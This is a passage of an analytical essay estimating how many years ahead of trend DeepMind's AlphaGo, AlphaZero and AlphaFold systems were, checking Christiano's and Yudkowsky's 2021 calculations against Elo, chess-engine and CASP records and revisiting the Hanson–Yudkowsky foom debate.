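Versions of a single program make an especially narrow pool. A new version learns by beating recent earlier versions, so it may gain more points against them than it would against an unrelated opponent of the same strength. DeepMind included the games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in its 2017 rating calculations because ratings from self-play alone came out unrealistically high. Those games tie the scale to human players up to about 3,700. Above that, the only human evidence is a series of wins, which cannot show how large the lead was. Adding up the published differences would put the final AlphaGo Zero some 1,500 points above Lee Sedol, which would mean he could expect to win about one game in several thousand.

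## How many years ahead of trend the Go systems were

On 21 September 2021 Christiano estimated how many years ahead of the earlier trend DeepMind's Go programs were. He asked anyone who knew more to correct him, and the log of his conversation with Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra has enough detail to check each step. His first message put the lead at about five or six years. Two and a half hours later he raised it to seven to nine, and he afterwards edited that to about ten. AI Impacts sets its threshold for a discontinuity at ten years, so whether Go counts as one depends on fairly small choices in the arithmetic.

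### The count in stones

Christiano took his trend from Grace's estimate of about one stone a year, and put the best programs of 2012 at 4 or 5 amateur dan. By DeepMind's conversion of ratings into grades, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 or 5 stones stronger than those programs. It arrived about four years later, so it was close to the trend, and he attributed one stone of the gain to greater run-time compute. Because professional grades are so narrow, he thought this version was only another stone or two behind the best humans, and that DeepMind could predictably close the gap with more hardware. He therefore did not consider beating the best human a big discontinuity.

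He added that this understated the jump. AlphaGo was a prototype and still improving rapidly when it played Lee Sedol, so he preferred to measure the system DeepMind ended up with, which he put about 8 stones above AlphaGo. He called this system AlphaZero, but the paper he linked to and the ratings he used are for AlphaGo Zero.

That makes 12 or 13 stones in five years, compared with the five expected from the trend. The surplus is 7 or 8 stones, though Christiano wrote 7 to 10. He subtracted about 3 stones to account for compute and put the result at six years ahead of trend. He then lowered his estimate to five years because he suspected that DeepMind's way of calculating ratings exaggerated the margin.

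Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in handicap stones. He argued that Elo was the obvious metric and asked what the history of computer chess would look like in pawn handicaps. He was also very surprised by the 8-stone figure. He would not have been shocked to learn that a perfect player could not beat Lee after giving him a nine-stone handicap, which would leave little room for a program 8 stones better than AlphaGo. He thought, from his own sense of the game, that going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years was an enormous leap.

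Christiano replied that he was not counting handicaps. He used "stone" to mean a fixed amount of Elo, equal to one stone among ordinary amateurs. He had taken the conversion from DeepMind, although he did not entirely believe it. Yudkowsky accepted this.

### The count in Elo

Christiano then did the calculation again in Elo. He took DeepMind's 230 points a stone, an earlier rate of progress of about 200 points a year, and a final system 3,200 points above the programs of 2012:

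$$\frac{3200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years ahead}$$

He deducted at least two years for run-time hardware and some more for self-play, which inflates rating differences at the top of the scale. That left seven to nine years. In a later edit, he wrote that his best guess, all things considered, was probably ten, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5". He did not explain the increase from his earlier range. He also conceded that he had understated how much of the gap lay in reaching Lee's level.

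Christiano's estimate rose from five or six years to ten because he rounded the trend down, counted a larger gain and deducted less for compute, not because he changed units. If a stone is always 230 Elo points, one stone a year is 230 points a year, which he rounded down to 200. Using 230 gives nine years instead of eleven. The gain of 3,200 points is nearly 14 stones, up from the 12 or 13 he had counted before. He also deducted about two years for compute instead of 3 stones, which adds roughly one more year.

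### Checking the inputs

The gain of 3,200 points agrees with the published ratings. On DeepMind's 2017 chart, Crazy Stone was rated about 1,900 and the final AlphaGo Zero a little over 5,000. The figure of 8 stones is also right if measured from the version that played Fan Hui. Yudkowsky seems to have taken it as the lead over the version that played Lee, but the gain over that version is about 6 stones.

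Christiano's estimate that one or two stones separated the AlphaGo that beat Fan from the best humans is too low. The version that beat Lee was about 600 points, or about 2.6 stones, stronger than the one that beat Fan. Fan's and Lee's own ratings also suggest a larger gap. The forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* gives Fan's goratings.org rating as 2,984, which the poster thinks may be too high because most of Fan's wins were against other Europeans. Brundage put Lee at about 3,500, so the two men were more than 2 stones apart.

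Results from slow games support the older programs' 5 dan rating, which Yudkowsky also doubted. He wondered whether it depended on narrow conditions, such as fast games. When Zen beat Takemiya with a four-stone handicap in 2012, each side had three hours, according to the match list on computer-go.info. Franz-Josef Dickhut had an hour for each game in his matches with Crazy Stone and Zen, and each program won one of its four games. A 25% score implies a deficit of about 190 Elo points, which places the programs less than one grade below his 6 dan. Eight games is a small sample, but the results fit the server rating. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes the KGS scale as slightly weaker than the European one, which might lower the starting point by a fraction of a stone.

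The doubt about the dan grade matters less for the second calculation, which starts from Crazy Stone's measured Elo. The grade affects that calculation only through the earlier trend.

The starting date is a weaker input. DeepMind tested Crazy Stone for its January 2016 paper, and Christiano treated the result as the level of 2012. This is reasonable, since the best programs had hardly improved in between. But the formula subtracts the elapsed time, so starting from 2015 makes the lead three years longer.

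### Other rates and other starting years

The table keeps the gain at 3,200 Elo points and the conversion at 230 points per stone, and varies the earlier rate of progress and the starting year. It makes no deduction for hardware or inflated ratings.

| Earlier trend | Stones a year | Elo a year | Years ahead, from 2012 | Years ahead, from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zen's rank on KGS, 2009–2012 | 1.33 | 307 | 5 | 8 |
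| Grace's estimate for three decades | 1 | 230 | 9 | 12 |
| Christiano's Elo rate | 0.87 | 200 | 11 | 14 |
| Matches with people, 1991–2012 | 0.75 | 173 | 14 | 17 |
| Matches with people, 1991–2015 | 0.67 | 153 | – | 19 |

*Computers are very good at the game of Go* records Zen's rise from 1 dan to 5 dan, which gives the smallest lead. That rise reflects one strong program over three unusually good years, after which Zen stopped improving. Grace judged Zen's progress over a similar period to be closer to one dan a year. The matches with people give the largest lead, partly because the last row includes the flat years before AlphaGo.

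Both starting years are defensible. In a list of records, the last one before AlphaGo dates from 2012, and the three years without a new record count as time in which the field fell behind trend. Only the part of AlphaGo's gain beyond what was needed to catch up then counts as ahead of trend. In a list of the best program at the end of each year, which AI Impacts used for chess, the last point before AlphaGo is at the end of 2014 or in 2015, and the whole gain falls within about two or three years.

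Another baseline uses only the years just before AlphaGo. Programs beat 9-dan professionals with a four-stone handicap every year from 2012 to 2015, and Zen did so with three stones in March 2016. One stone in four years is about 58 Elo points a year, and at that rate the final system was more than 50 years ahead of trend. Few people would accept this baseline, since it rests on a handful of games and a single change in handicap. AI Impacts also considers a four-year plateau after a rapid rise too unclear a trend to call a jump from it robust. The plateau does explain why people who followed computer Go in 2015 might have seen a larger break than the long-run figures suggest.

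The number of years also depends on how fast a field was already improving. Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. A gain of 3,200 points in chess would therefore represent 64 years of progress, compared with 14 to 16 in Go.

### If a stone means a stone

Christiano's Elo definition satisfied Yudkowsky, but it left out handicap stones, the measure on which AlphaGo looks most ordinary. Zen's four-stone win over Takemiya in March 2012 corresponds to about 5½ dan on the scale that computer-go.info uses, and a 9-dan professional such as Lee corresponds to 9 dan. Programs therefore gained about 3½ stones in the four years to March 2016. At one stone a year, that would have taken 3½ years, so AlphaGo was about half a year late.

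On DeepMind's scale, the same progress is about 1,800 Elo points, or 8 stones at Christiano's conversion rate. A real handicap stone must be worth some 500 points at this level, far more than among ordinary amateurs, or DeepMind's ratings must exaggerate the differences between programs, or both.

Real stones are a seriously flawed measure, though. Lee took no handicap, so his 4–1 defeat shows only that AlphaGo had reached roughly his level or passed it, and AlphaGo Zero's published matches are all against other programs. If Yudkowsky is right that even a perfect player would struggle to give Lee nine stones, progress measured in real stones must slow down and stop, much as GDT scores do as they approach 100, and the measure would hide most of the improvement after March 2016.

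Elo has the opposite problem, because it can keep rising as long as each new version beats the previous one. In her 2013 report, Grace warned that progress that is slowing on one measure is always speeding up on some other. She gave the example of chess programs, where each doubling of speed adds a similar number of Elo points while the number of positions examined grows exponentially.

The shape of the trend also depends on whether progress is measured in stones or Elo. If programs gained one real stone a year throughout, their yearly gain in Elo was small while they were weak and grew as they improved. In that case, a thirty-year average understates the yearly Elo gain by 2012 and makes AlphaGo look further ahead of trend than it was. The table's constant 230 points doesn't account for this, and nobody has good enough ratings for the early programs to correct it.

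### Taking hardware out of both sides

Christiano subtracted the effect of better hardware from the gain, but the trend he compared it with included hardware progress. Grace estimates that faster hardware accounted for roughly half of the one-stone-a-year trend. A program that benefits from five years of ordinary hardware progress is therefore still on trend, and only gains from hardware beyond that should be subtracted.

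Suppose his 3 stones are this excess. Subtracting them and the 5 stones expected from the trend from the gain of nearly 14 leaves a surplus of about 6 stones. That is six years of progress at one stone a year, as in his first count. But hardware no longer explains any of this surplus, so it should be compared with the half stone a year that came from better algorithms, which makes it twelve years of progress. If the 3 stones were instead hardware's entire contribution, the lead over the algorithmic trend would be about 17 years.

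The hardware adjustment that AI Impacts had in mind for Go favours Yudkowsky. The exact figures are not very reliable, because they depend on a rough estimate that half the earlier progress came from hardware and on Christiano's guess of 3 stones. The direction of the adjustment is more certain, since removing hardware's contribution slows the earlier trend, and the remaining gain would have taken more years at that slower pace. Neither calculation considers training compute, and the Go programs before 2014 provide little basis for comparing it.

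### One jump or four

The calculations so far treat everything from 2012 to October 2017 as one leap, but DeepMind announced a series of programs. AI Impacts counts only progress made "on one occasion", which suggests measuring each program against the one before it. The next table does this using Christiano's rate of 200 Elo points a year, starting from Crazy Stone's rating and the date of Zen's win over Takemiya.

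| Program | Gain over the previous point | Years of progress at the old rate | Years that passed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version, Oct 2015 | 1,200 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version, Mar 2016 | 600 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master, May 2017 | 1,100 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days, Oct 2017 | 300 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| All four together | 3,200 | 16.0 | 5.6 | 10.4 |

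No single program was close to ten years ahead of trend, and the four leads add up to just over ten. The total is slightly below Christiano's eleven years because more than five years passed between March 2012 and October 2017. Starting from 2015 instead raises the first program's lead to about six years and leaves the others unchanged.

AI Impacts' own practice favours counting the jumps separately. For superconductors it lists a jump of 26 years in 1986 and two more, of 140 and 10 years, in 1987, although the discoveries came in quick succession. AI Impacts might even have started a new trend for DeepMind's programs. AlphaGo improved by around 1,500 Elo points a year between October 2015 and March 2016, and by that pace Master was half a year late.

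Counting the jumps separately, however, makes the result depend on when DeepMind published. If it had kept its work secret until October 2017, the same research would have produced one jump of more than ten years. The programs came from one continuing project at one laboratory, and its publication dates don't show how abruptly the technology improved. The combined figure is more useful for estimating how far ahead of its rivals a single AI developer could get. The separate announcements matter when the question is how much warning outsiders would have had, since anyone could see in January 2016 that the old trend no longer held.

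By any count, the Go systems' lead is far below the 100 years that AI Impacts requires for a large discontinuity and close to the minimum for a moderate one. At the long-run rates, counting from 2012 gives a lead of 9 to 14 years before deductions, and inflated self-play ratings could reduce that by several years. The rating differences above Lee's level total about 1,400 points, or seven years at Christiano's rate, and no games against people confirm their size. If they were too large by a third, the combined lead would fall from ten years to about eight.

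### The charge of hindsight

Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was that people can always choose a metric afterwards, and he suspected that somebody had done this with Go, adjusting the measure until the result seemed predictable. Later the same day, in a logged discussion with Christiano and Cotra, he argued more generally that "trend lines permit anything", since people can search the past for a line that leads to what happened. He imagined someone fitting a hyperbolic curve to the last few years before the end of the world and concluding that nothing had departed from trend.

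Christiano answered that his Go graph dated from 2014, so it was not made with hindsight. The graph was older than he said. MIRI (2013) announced Grace's report on 2 August 2013, and the report was last revised that December. Grace's estimate of one stone a year came before DeepMind's first match, so it could not have been chosen to make AlphaGo look normal.

The reply covers only the rate. Christiano chose the 2012 baseline, the conversion into Elo and the deductions in 2021, when he knew the outcome. The second-to-last table shows that such choices can change the answer by ten years or more. But several of his choices worked against him. He measured the final system instead of the version that beat Lee, which was nearly on schedule by his first count. When Yudkowsky asked for Elo, Christiano recalculated and roughly doubled his first estimate.

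The final system was nine years ahead of trend by Grace's published rate and DeepMind's conversion, with no deductions. That is probably the estimate least open to the charge. Yudkowsky offered no calculation of his own. He said he could not have predicted in 2015 that Go in particular would break above its trend, and that he would have had to bet on a portfolio of trends, expecting some to break.

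## AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and the argument about generality

The trend in Go is estimated from a few dozen handicap games and the server ranks of a few programs. Chess has a much better record. Programmers have worked on it since the 1950s, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a Swedish association's ratings of the best programs go back to 1984. With AlphaZero, DeepMind applied the method it had developed for Go to chess, a field with a longer history and more competitors. If the method itself produces jumps, one should appear in chess too.

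### How one algorithm learned three games

AlphaGo Zero relied on features of Go that other games lack. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, removed them. A Go game always has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning. Chess and shogi games can end in draws, so AlphaZero counts a win as $+1$, a draw as 0 and a loss as $-1$, and its network estimates the expected result $z$ from position $s$:

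$$v(s) \approx \mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$$

A position with a 10% chance of a win, an 85% chance of a draw and a 5% chance of a loss has a value of 0.05.

Rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change who is winning, so AlphaGo Zero turned every training position into eight. This symmetry does not hold in chess, where pawns move only forwards, so AlphaZero does without the extra positions. AlphaGo Zero replaced its best network only when a new one scored 55% against it, whereas AlphaZero updates a single network continually and always generates games with the latest version. DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for Go, but it used the same settings for all three of AlphaZero's games, apart from the amount of random exploration and, in the final version, the schedule for the size of the training updates.

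People still had to describe each game to the program. DeepMind encoded a chess position as a stack of 8 by 8 grids showing where each kind of piece stands, with further grids for details such as castling rights. It encoded a move as a choice among 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 possibilities in chess and 11,259 in shogi. AlphaZero also used a perfect simulator of the rules to look ahead. The algorithm is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so no single network plays both chess and Go.

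Stockfish, the open-source program that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), had the same basic design as Deep Blue. It scored a position by a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as the value of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. It evaluated about 60 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 60,000. It used alpha-beta search, which assumes that both sides play their best moves and abandons a line as soon as one reply proves it worse than an alternative already found. Stockfish's programmers had added many chess-specific rules for deciding which lines to search more deeply.

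Before AlphaZero, Monte Carlo tree search had done poorly in chess, and alpha-beta programs that used neural networks could not compete with those that used faster handcrafted evaluation. Silver and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search works well with a neural network because it averages the network's estimates for many positions, so the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search always takes the best score it can find, so a single large error can pass up the tree and decide the move.

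Chess programs that learned improved for two decades before AlphaZero but remained weaker than the best programs. NeuroChess (1995) won 13% of its games against a standard program, GNU Chess, when both were limited to a shallow search. Meep (2009) won 13 of 15 games against international masters, who rank just below grandmasters. Giraffe (2015) played at about the level of an international master, and DeepChess (2016) at that of a strong grandmaster. Matthew Lai, who wrote Giraffe, then worked on AlphaZero. Anyone who had followed these programs would have had some warning of AlphaZero, just as the Go networks of 2014 and 2015 gave some warning of AlphaGo.

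The table combines data from the December 2017 preprint and the final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2018). The Elo leads are calculated from the 2018 scores.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish 8 | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days |
| Self-play games (2017) | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
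| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours (2017), 13 days (2018) |
| Time to overtake an earlier program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | about 2 hours (Elmo) | 8 hours (2017), 30 hours (2018) (Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo) |
| 2017 match, wins–draws–losses | 28–72–0 | 90–2–8 | 60–0–40 |
| 2018 match | 155–839–6 | won 91.2% | won 61% |
| Elo lead implied in 2018 | 52 | about 400 | about 80 |

DeepMind used games at one second a move to judge when AlphaZero had overtaken each program. The training times also depend on 5,000 chips generating games in parallel. The machine that played the matches had four chips and would have needed about seven months to generate the games from the first four hours of chess training.

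AlphaZero did not set a record in Go, because it beat only the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, and the 40-day version was about 500 Elo points stronger. In shogi, it beat Elmo by a wide margin, and it scored 46% even with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time. Shogi had received less attention than chess, and its best programs had only recently beaten human champions. AI Impacts did not examine shogi. A lead of 400 Elo points would be at least ten years ahead of trend only if shogi programs had been improving by about 40 points a year or less.

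### The dispute over the Stockfish match

Many chess players objected to the conditions of the first match. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* quoted Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who said that a fixed minute per move disabled the code for deciding when to spend extra time, which Stockfish's developers had worked hard on. He also said that DeepMind had used a year-old version, with more search threads than anyone had properly tested and far too little memory for storing positions it had already searched. He expected many more draws under normal conditions, and called the claim of four hours' learning "highly misleading" given the hardware behind it. But he thought AlphaZero could have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it.

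The most common complaint was about the fixed time of one minute per move. In The Register's *Checkmate* (2017), the researcher Jose Camacho Collados found this odd because engines and people normally get a total time for the game and decide how to divide it. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said that Stockfish had in effect run on his laptop while AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer, but AlphaZero used hardware on that scale only in training, not in the match.

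The 2018 paper answered most of these criticisms. DeepMind gave each program three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and ran Stockfish on 44 processor cores, as in the TCEC championship. Of 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It also won matches that started from common human openings and from positions chosen by the TCEC, and it beat both a Stockfish with a strong opening book and the newest development version, from January 2018. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reports that it won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and lost only when it had a thirtieth.

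Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84% under the fairer conditions of the second match. AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57.45%, and its lead from 100 Elo points to 52. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the smaller lead, because the 95% confidence intervals are about 68 to 134 points for the first match and 44 to 60 for the second. AlphaZero was still clearly stronger than the Stockfish of the time.

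No one can say what an equal amount of hardware would be for AlphaZero and Stockfish, because Stockfish could not use AlphaZero's chips and AlphaZero was not designed for ordinary processors. The 2018 paper compares one of AlphaZero's chips with a high-end graphics card, so a well-funded hobbyist could have afforded a comparable machine.

### AlphaZero on the chess record

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard computers at tournament speed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* compared the best program's rating at the end of each year with a linear trend. The only jump that stood out was in 2008, when the top rating was four years ahead of the trend.

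Even that jump came partly from a change in testing. In 2008 the association moved some programs from 1.2 GHz computers with 256 megabytes of memory to 2.4 GHz computers with two gigabytes. At the same time, a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less.

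In September 2021 Christiano asked Yudkowsky how he pictured the graph of chess strength. Yudkowsky guessed that it rose a little with Deep Blue, levelled off and then jumped with AlphaZero and its relatives, though he said he had no strong opinion. The 2008 bump matches neither event. AlphaZero is not on the list because DeepMind never released it, so its place has to be inferred from its matches with Stockfish.

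The next table does this, using Grace's long-run rate of 50 Elo points a year and adding two later versions of Stockfish.

| Comparison | Gain in Elo | Years of progress at 50 a year | Years that passed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero over Stockfish 8, first match | 100 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaZero over Stockfish 8, 2018 match | 52 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stockfish 12 over Stockfish 11 (2020) | 130 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
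| Stockfish 14 over Stockfish 7 (2016–2021) | 400 | 8.0 | 5 | 3 |

The zero in the second row is probably slightly too low. AlphaZero also beat the Stockfish of January 2018, and a 52-point lead over that version would put it about a year ahead. Either way, the figure for chess is far below the nine to fourteen years for Go.

The best objection to this calculation is that Elo compresses differences when most games are drawn, as Silver and colleagues point out. With 84% draws, a program that never lost would lead by only about 56 points, so AlphaZero's lead of 52 was almost the largest possible. AlphaZero won 26 games for each one it lost. That ratio looks more like a jump than 52 points does, but nobody has a thirty-year trend of such ratios to compare it with. Large ratios are also not unique to AlphaZero. Stockfish 13, from early 2021, won 60 times as many pairs of games as it lost against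 a version one year older.

AlphaZero could play level with Stockfish using somewhere between a tenth and a thirtieth of Stockfish's thinking time. If computers double in speed every two years, this lead is worth seven to ten years of better hardware, or about half that if better programming has contributed as much as hardware. Part of the lead came from AlphaZero's specialised chips, so I would give this measure less weight than the match results. AlphaZero also won with a tenth of the time while searching a thousandth as many positions per second, so it examined one ten-thousandth as many positions. But programmers were trying to win games, and had no reason to minimise the number of positions.

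### How soon the older engines caught up

In January 2018 Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, and others released Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on DeepMind's published method. One of DeepMind's chips would have needed about five years to play AlphaZero's 44 million chess training games, so volunteers pooled their computers. Romstad had said in December 2017 that such a project might work. Within about a year, Leela reached the 100-game final of the TCEC championship.

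| Final ended | Winner | Score | Winner's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Stockfish | 50.5–49.5 | 3 |
| May 2019 | Leela | 53.5–46.5 | 24 |
| April 2020 | Leela | 52.5–47.5 | 17 |
| July 2020 | Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 | 24 |
| October 2020 | Stockfish | 54.5–45.5 | 31 |
| February 2021 | Stockfish | 53–47 | 21 |

In these six finals, neither program led by more than about 31 points, which is less than a year's progress. (In the October 2019 final, Stockfish beat AllieStein, another neural-network program.) Stockfish won the February 2019 and July 2020 finals with handcrafted evaluation, so the older design had drawn level with the new one about fourteen months after the AlphaZero preprint. Leela was not AlphaZero, and a direct rematch never took place. AlphaZero might also have improved further with more effort, since DeepMind wanted a general method and trained it on chess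 for only nine hours. But Leela's volunteers kept working on chess and did not build a large lead.

Stockfish then adopted a neural network too. The design, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), came from computer shogi, and Chess Programming Wiki credits Hisayori Noda with bringing it to Stockfish in 2019. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the network can update its previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes it fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the new program examined more than 50 million positions a second, about half as many as before. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the developers settled in August 2020 on a hybrid that used the network when the two sides had roughly equal material and the handcrafted evaluation otherwise.

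Stockfish 12, released on 2 September 2020, was the first official version with the network. In a test quoted in the forum thread *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release?* (2020), it was 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11 over 49,862 games, and about 100 of those points came from the network. This gain exceeded AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because only 56% of the games were drawn. The Stockfish developers announced in 2021 that version 14 was at least 400 points ahead of version 7, a gain of about 80 points a year. They credited part of the latest improvement to a collaboration with the Leela team.

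These gains were measured against earlier versions of Stockfish, which may exaggerate them, as self-play tests did in Go. If the gains are accurate, neural networks put the best chess program about three years ahead of the long-run trend between 2016 and 2021. Progress sped up, but the gains were spread over several releases and two rival designs.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 about whether a single AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called going "foom". MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They resumed the argument in October 2017, after DeepMind had announced AlphaGo Zero and about seven weeks before the AlphaZero preprint, so AlphaZero was a test of what both had just written.

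In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky recalled that Hanson had expected architecture, the basic design of a system, to matter less than accumulated knowledge and specialised components made by many companies. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero had become stronger without using centuries of human Go knowledge. He also thought Hanson's view implied that no single laboratory should have been able to pull far ahead, because it would need components developed by other firms. He added that Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, without any AI improving itself. He admitted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that he would have bet against such fast progress and lost.

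Chess partly supports his point about knowledge. Chess programs had more human knowledge built into them than programs in almost any other field, and AlphaZero beat the best of them without using any of it. *Learning to Play* concludes that AlphaZero was the first program to be both general and strong. But decades of work had made Stockfish so strong that AlphaZero's lead over it was small. Stockfish's developers later replaced much of its handcrafted evaluation with a neural network but kept its search, and the new version came out ahead of Leela, which used neither handcrafted evaluation nor Stockfish's kind of search.

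Yudkowsky's point about laboratories held up less well. He had suggested that if others could not build an AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise or both. Volunteers matched the best chess program within about fourteen months of the AlphaZero preprint. They worked from DeepMind's published description, so their success is only weak evidence about what would happen if a laboratory kept its methods secret. AlphaZero went through decades of progress in computer chess during training and overtook Stockfish in four hours, but it raised the best program's rating by only about a year's normal progress.

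Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could improve relative to everyone else, over a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He thought average progress across all fields had been slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries. He noted that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting methods and linear regression. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool but doubted that it was close to the last one needed. He said most software problems still require complex combinations of simple tools, and in such systems the architecture matters less than the many details. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of strong, broad systems such as, arguably, the human brain.

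A reader answered that AlphaGo Zero had replaced a complicated combination of tools rather than just adding one to the list. AlphaZero strengthened this objection in December by beating Stockfish. Stockfish was the kind of program Hanson described, with many specialised parts that people had refined over years. AlphaZero's design was simple and also worked for shogi and Go, so the complexity that had made the best chess programs strong was not necessary. Hanson's reply still applies if AlphaZero counts as a single tool for games with known rules and no hidden information. Playing three such games is a much narrower achievement than doing the work of an economy.

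The chess record fits Hanson's view of innovation better than his view of architecture. After AlphaGo, he argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that large lumps of innovation are rare and most value comes from many small ones. About 100 of Stockfish's 400 points came with the first neural evaluation, and most of the rest came from smaller improvements, some of them to the network. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that large, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance could change his mind. DeepMind's programs come close to that description in Go, but in chess the older design caught up with the same method within about a year.

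Another reader, who found Hanson's model more convincing, said that one simple program was a single data point. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if a long run of AI systems became more capable without becoming more complex. AlphaZero was a second data point, since it was simpler than AlphaGo Zero, also played chess and shogi, and was slightly stronger in Go after similar training. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented on the forum copy of Yudkowsky's post that much the same was true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. They too used a simple, standard design and a great deal of computation, and they beat more specialised programs at many tasks.

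## AlphaFold 2 and the record of protein structure prediction

AlphaZero could generate its own training data because the rules of a game determine who has won. No such rules can confirm a predicted protein structure. Someone has to measure the real one, and by 2021 laboratories had measured only about 100,000 different proteins out of billions of known sequences. Protein structure prediction was also a busier field than computer Go. Dozens of university groups had worked on it for decades and tested their methods against each other in CASP. If DeepMind's lead in Go came mostly from entering a neglected field, its lead in protein structure prediction should have been smaller.

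### Why related proteins reveal a shape

A chain of a few hundred amino acids could fold in far too many ways for a program to try them all. Some researchers simulate the physical forces between the atoms instead. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that this has proved very hard even for medium-sized proteins, because the simulations take too much computation and the models of the forces are not accurate enough. The recent progress came from studying how proteins evolved.

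Different species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. Mutations change the sequence over millions of years, but the versions mostly keep the same shape, because a protein that folds wrongly usually stops working. Suppose positions 20 and 85 are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein, where a positive charge at position 20 attracts a negative charge at position 85. A mutation that makes position 20 negative would push them apart, and a later mutation that makes position 85 positive would restore the attraction. Across the sequences of thousands of species, the two positions will therefore tend to change together, which biologists call co-evolution. They look for it by lining up the sequences in a multiple sequence alignment, where each row is one version of the protein and each column is one position.

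If position 20 touches 85, and 85 touches 140, then 20 and 140 may change together without touching. The simple statistics used in the 1990s could not distinguish these indirect links from direct ones. Around 2011, researchers began to fit a model to all the positions at once, which separates the two. Their methods predicted contacts, meaning pairs of amino acids less than 8 ångströms apart, and a separate program then searched for a shape with those contacts. The methods needed many related sequences, because a coincidence looks like co-evolution when there are only a few.

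In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group added a kind of neural network used to recognise images. The network treated the table of links between positions as a picture and used the whole table to correct each entry. For example, an isolated predicted contact is often a mistake, while a line of them probably means two stretches of the chain lie side by side.

The first AlphaFold, in 2018, went further by predicting distances. For every pair of amino acids, its network gave a probability for each range of distances. DeepMind combined these into a score for any proposed shape $x$:

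$$V(x) = -\sum_{i<j} \log \frac{p_{ij}(d_{ij}(x))}{q_{ij}(d_{ij}(x))}$$

Here $d_{ij}(x)$ is the distance between amino acids $i$ and $j$ in that shape, $p_{ij}$ is the probability the network gives that distance, and $q_{ij}$ is the probability expected without knowing the related sequences. A distance four times as likely as expected lowers the score by about 1.4. The program starts with a rough shape and keeps adjusting it in whatever direction lowers the total score.

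Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who competed in the 2018 round, describes in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) how DeepMind found this method. DeepMind first tried to assemble shapes from fragments, as other groups did, and discovered halfway through the competition that simple gradient descent worked just as well. Researchers were so used to feeding contacts into elaborate folding programs that few saw the programs were unnecessary.

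### The scores from 2006 to 2020

CASP's organisers sort the test proteins by difficulty. Template-based targets have a relative whose structure is already known. Free-modelling targets, the hardest, have no detectable relative of this kind. For most of CASP's history, progress came on the easier proteins. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) highlighted models from the 2006 round that improved on the best single template, and automatic servers that were catching up with human teams. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy on moderately hard proteins improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, while the difficult ones remained intractable.

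The table shows the best group's GDT score on free-modelling targets.

| Round | Year | Best GDT | Best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP7 to CASP9 | 2006–2010 | little change | university groups |
| CASP10 | 2012 | about 20 | university group |
| CASP11 | 2014 | about 22 | university group |
| CASP12 | 2016 | about 40 | university group |
| CASP13 | 2018 | about 58 | AlphaFold (next best about 50) |
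| CASP14 | 2020 | 87 | AlphaFold 2 |

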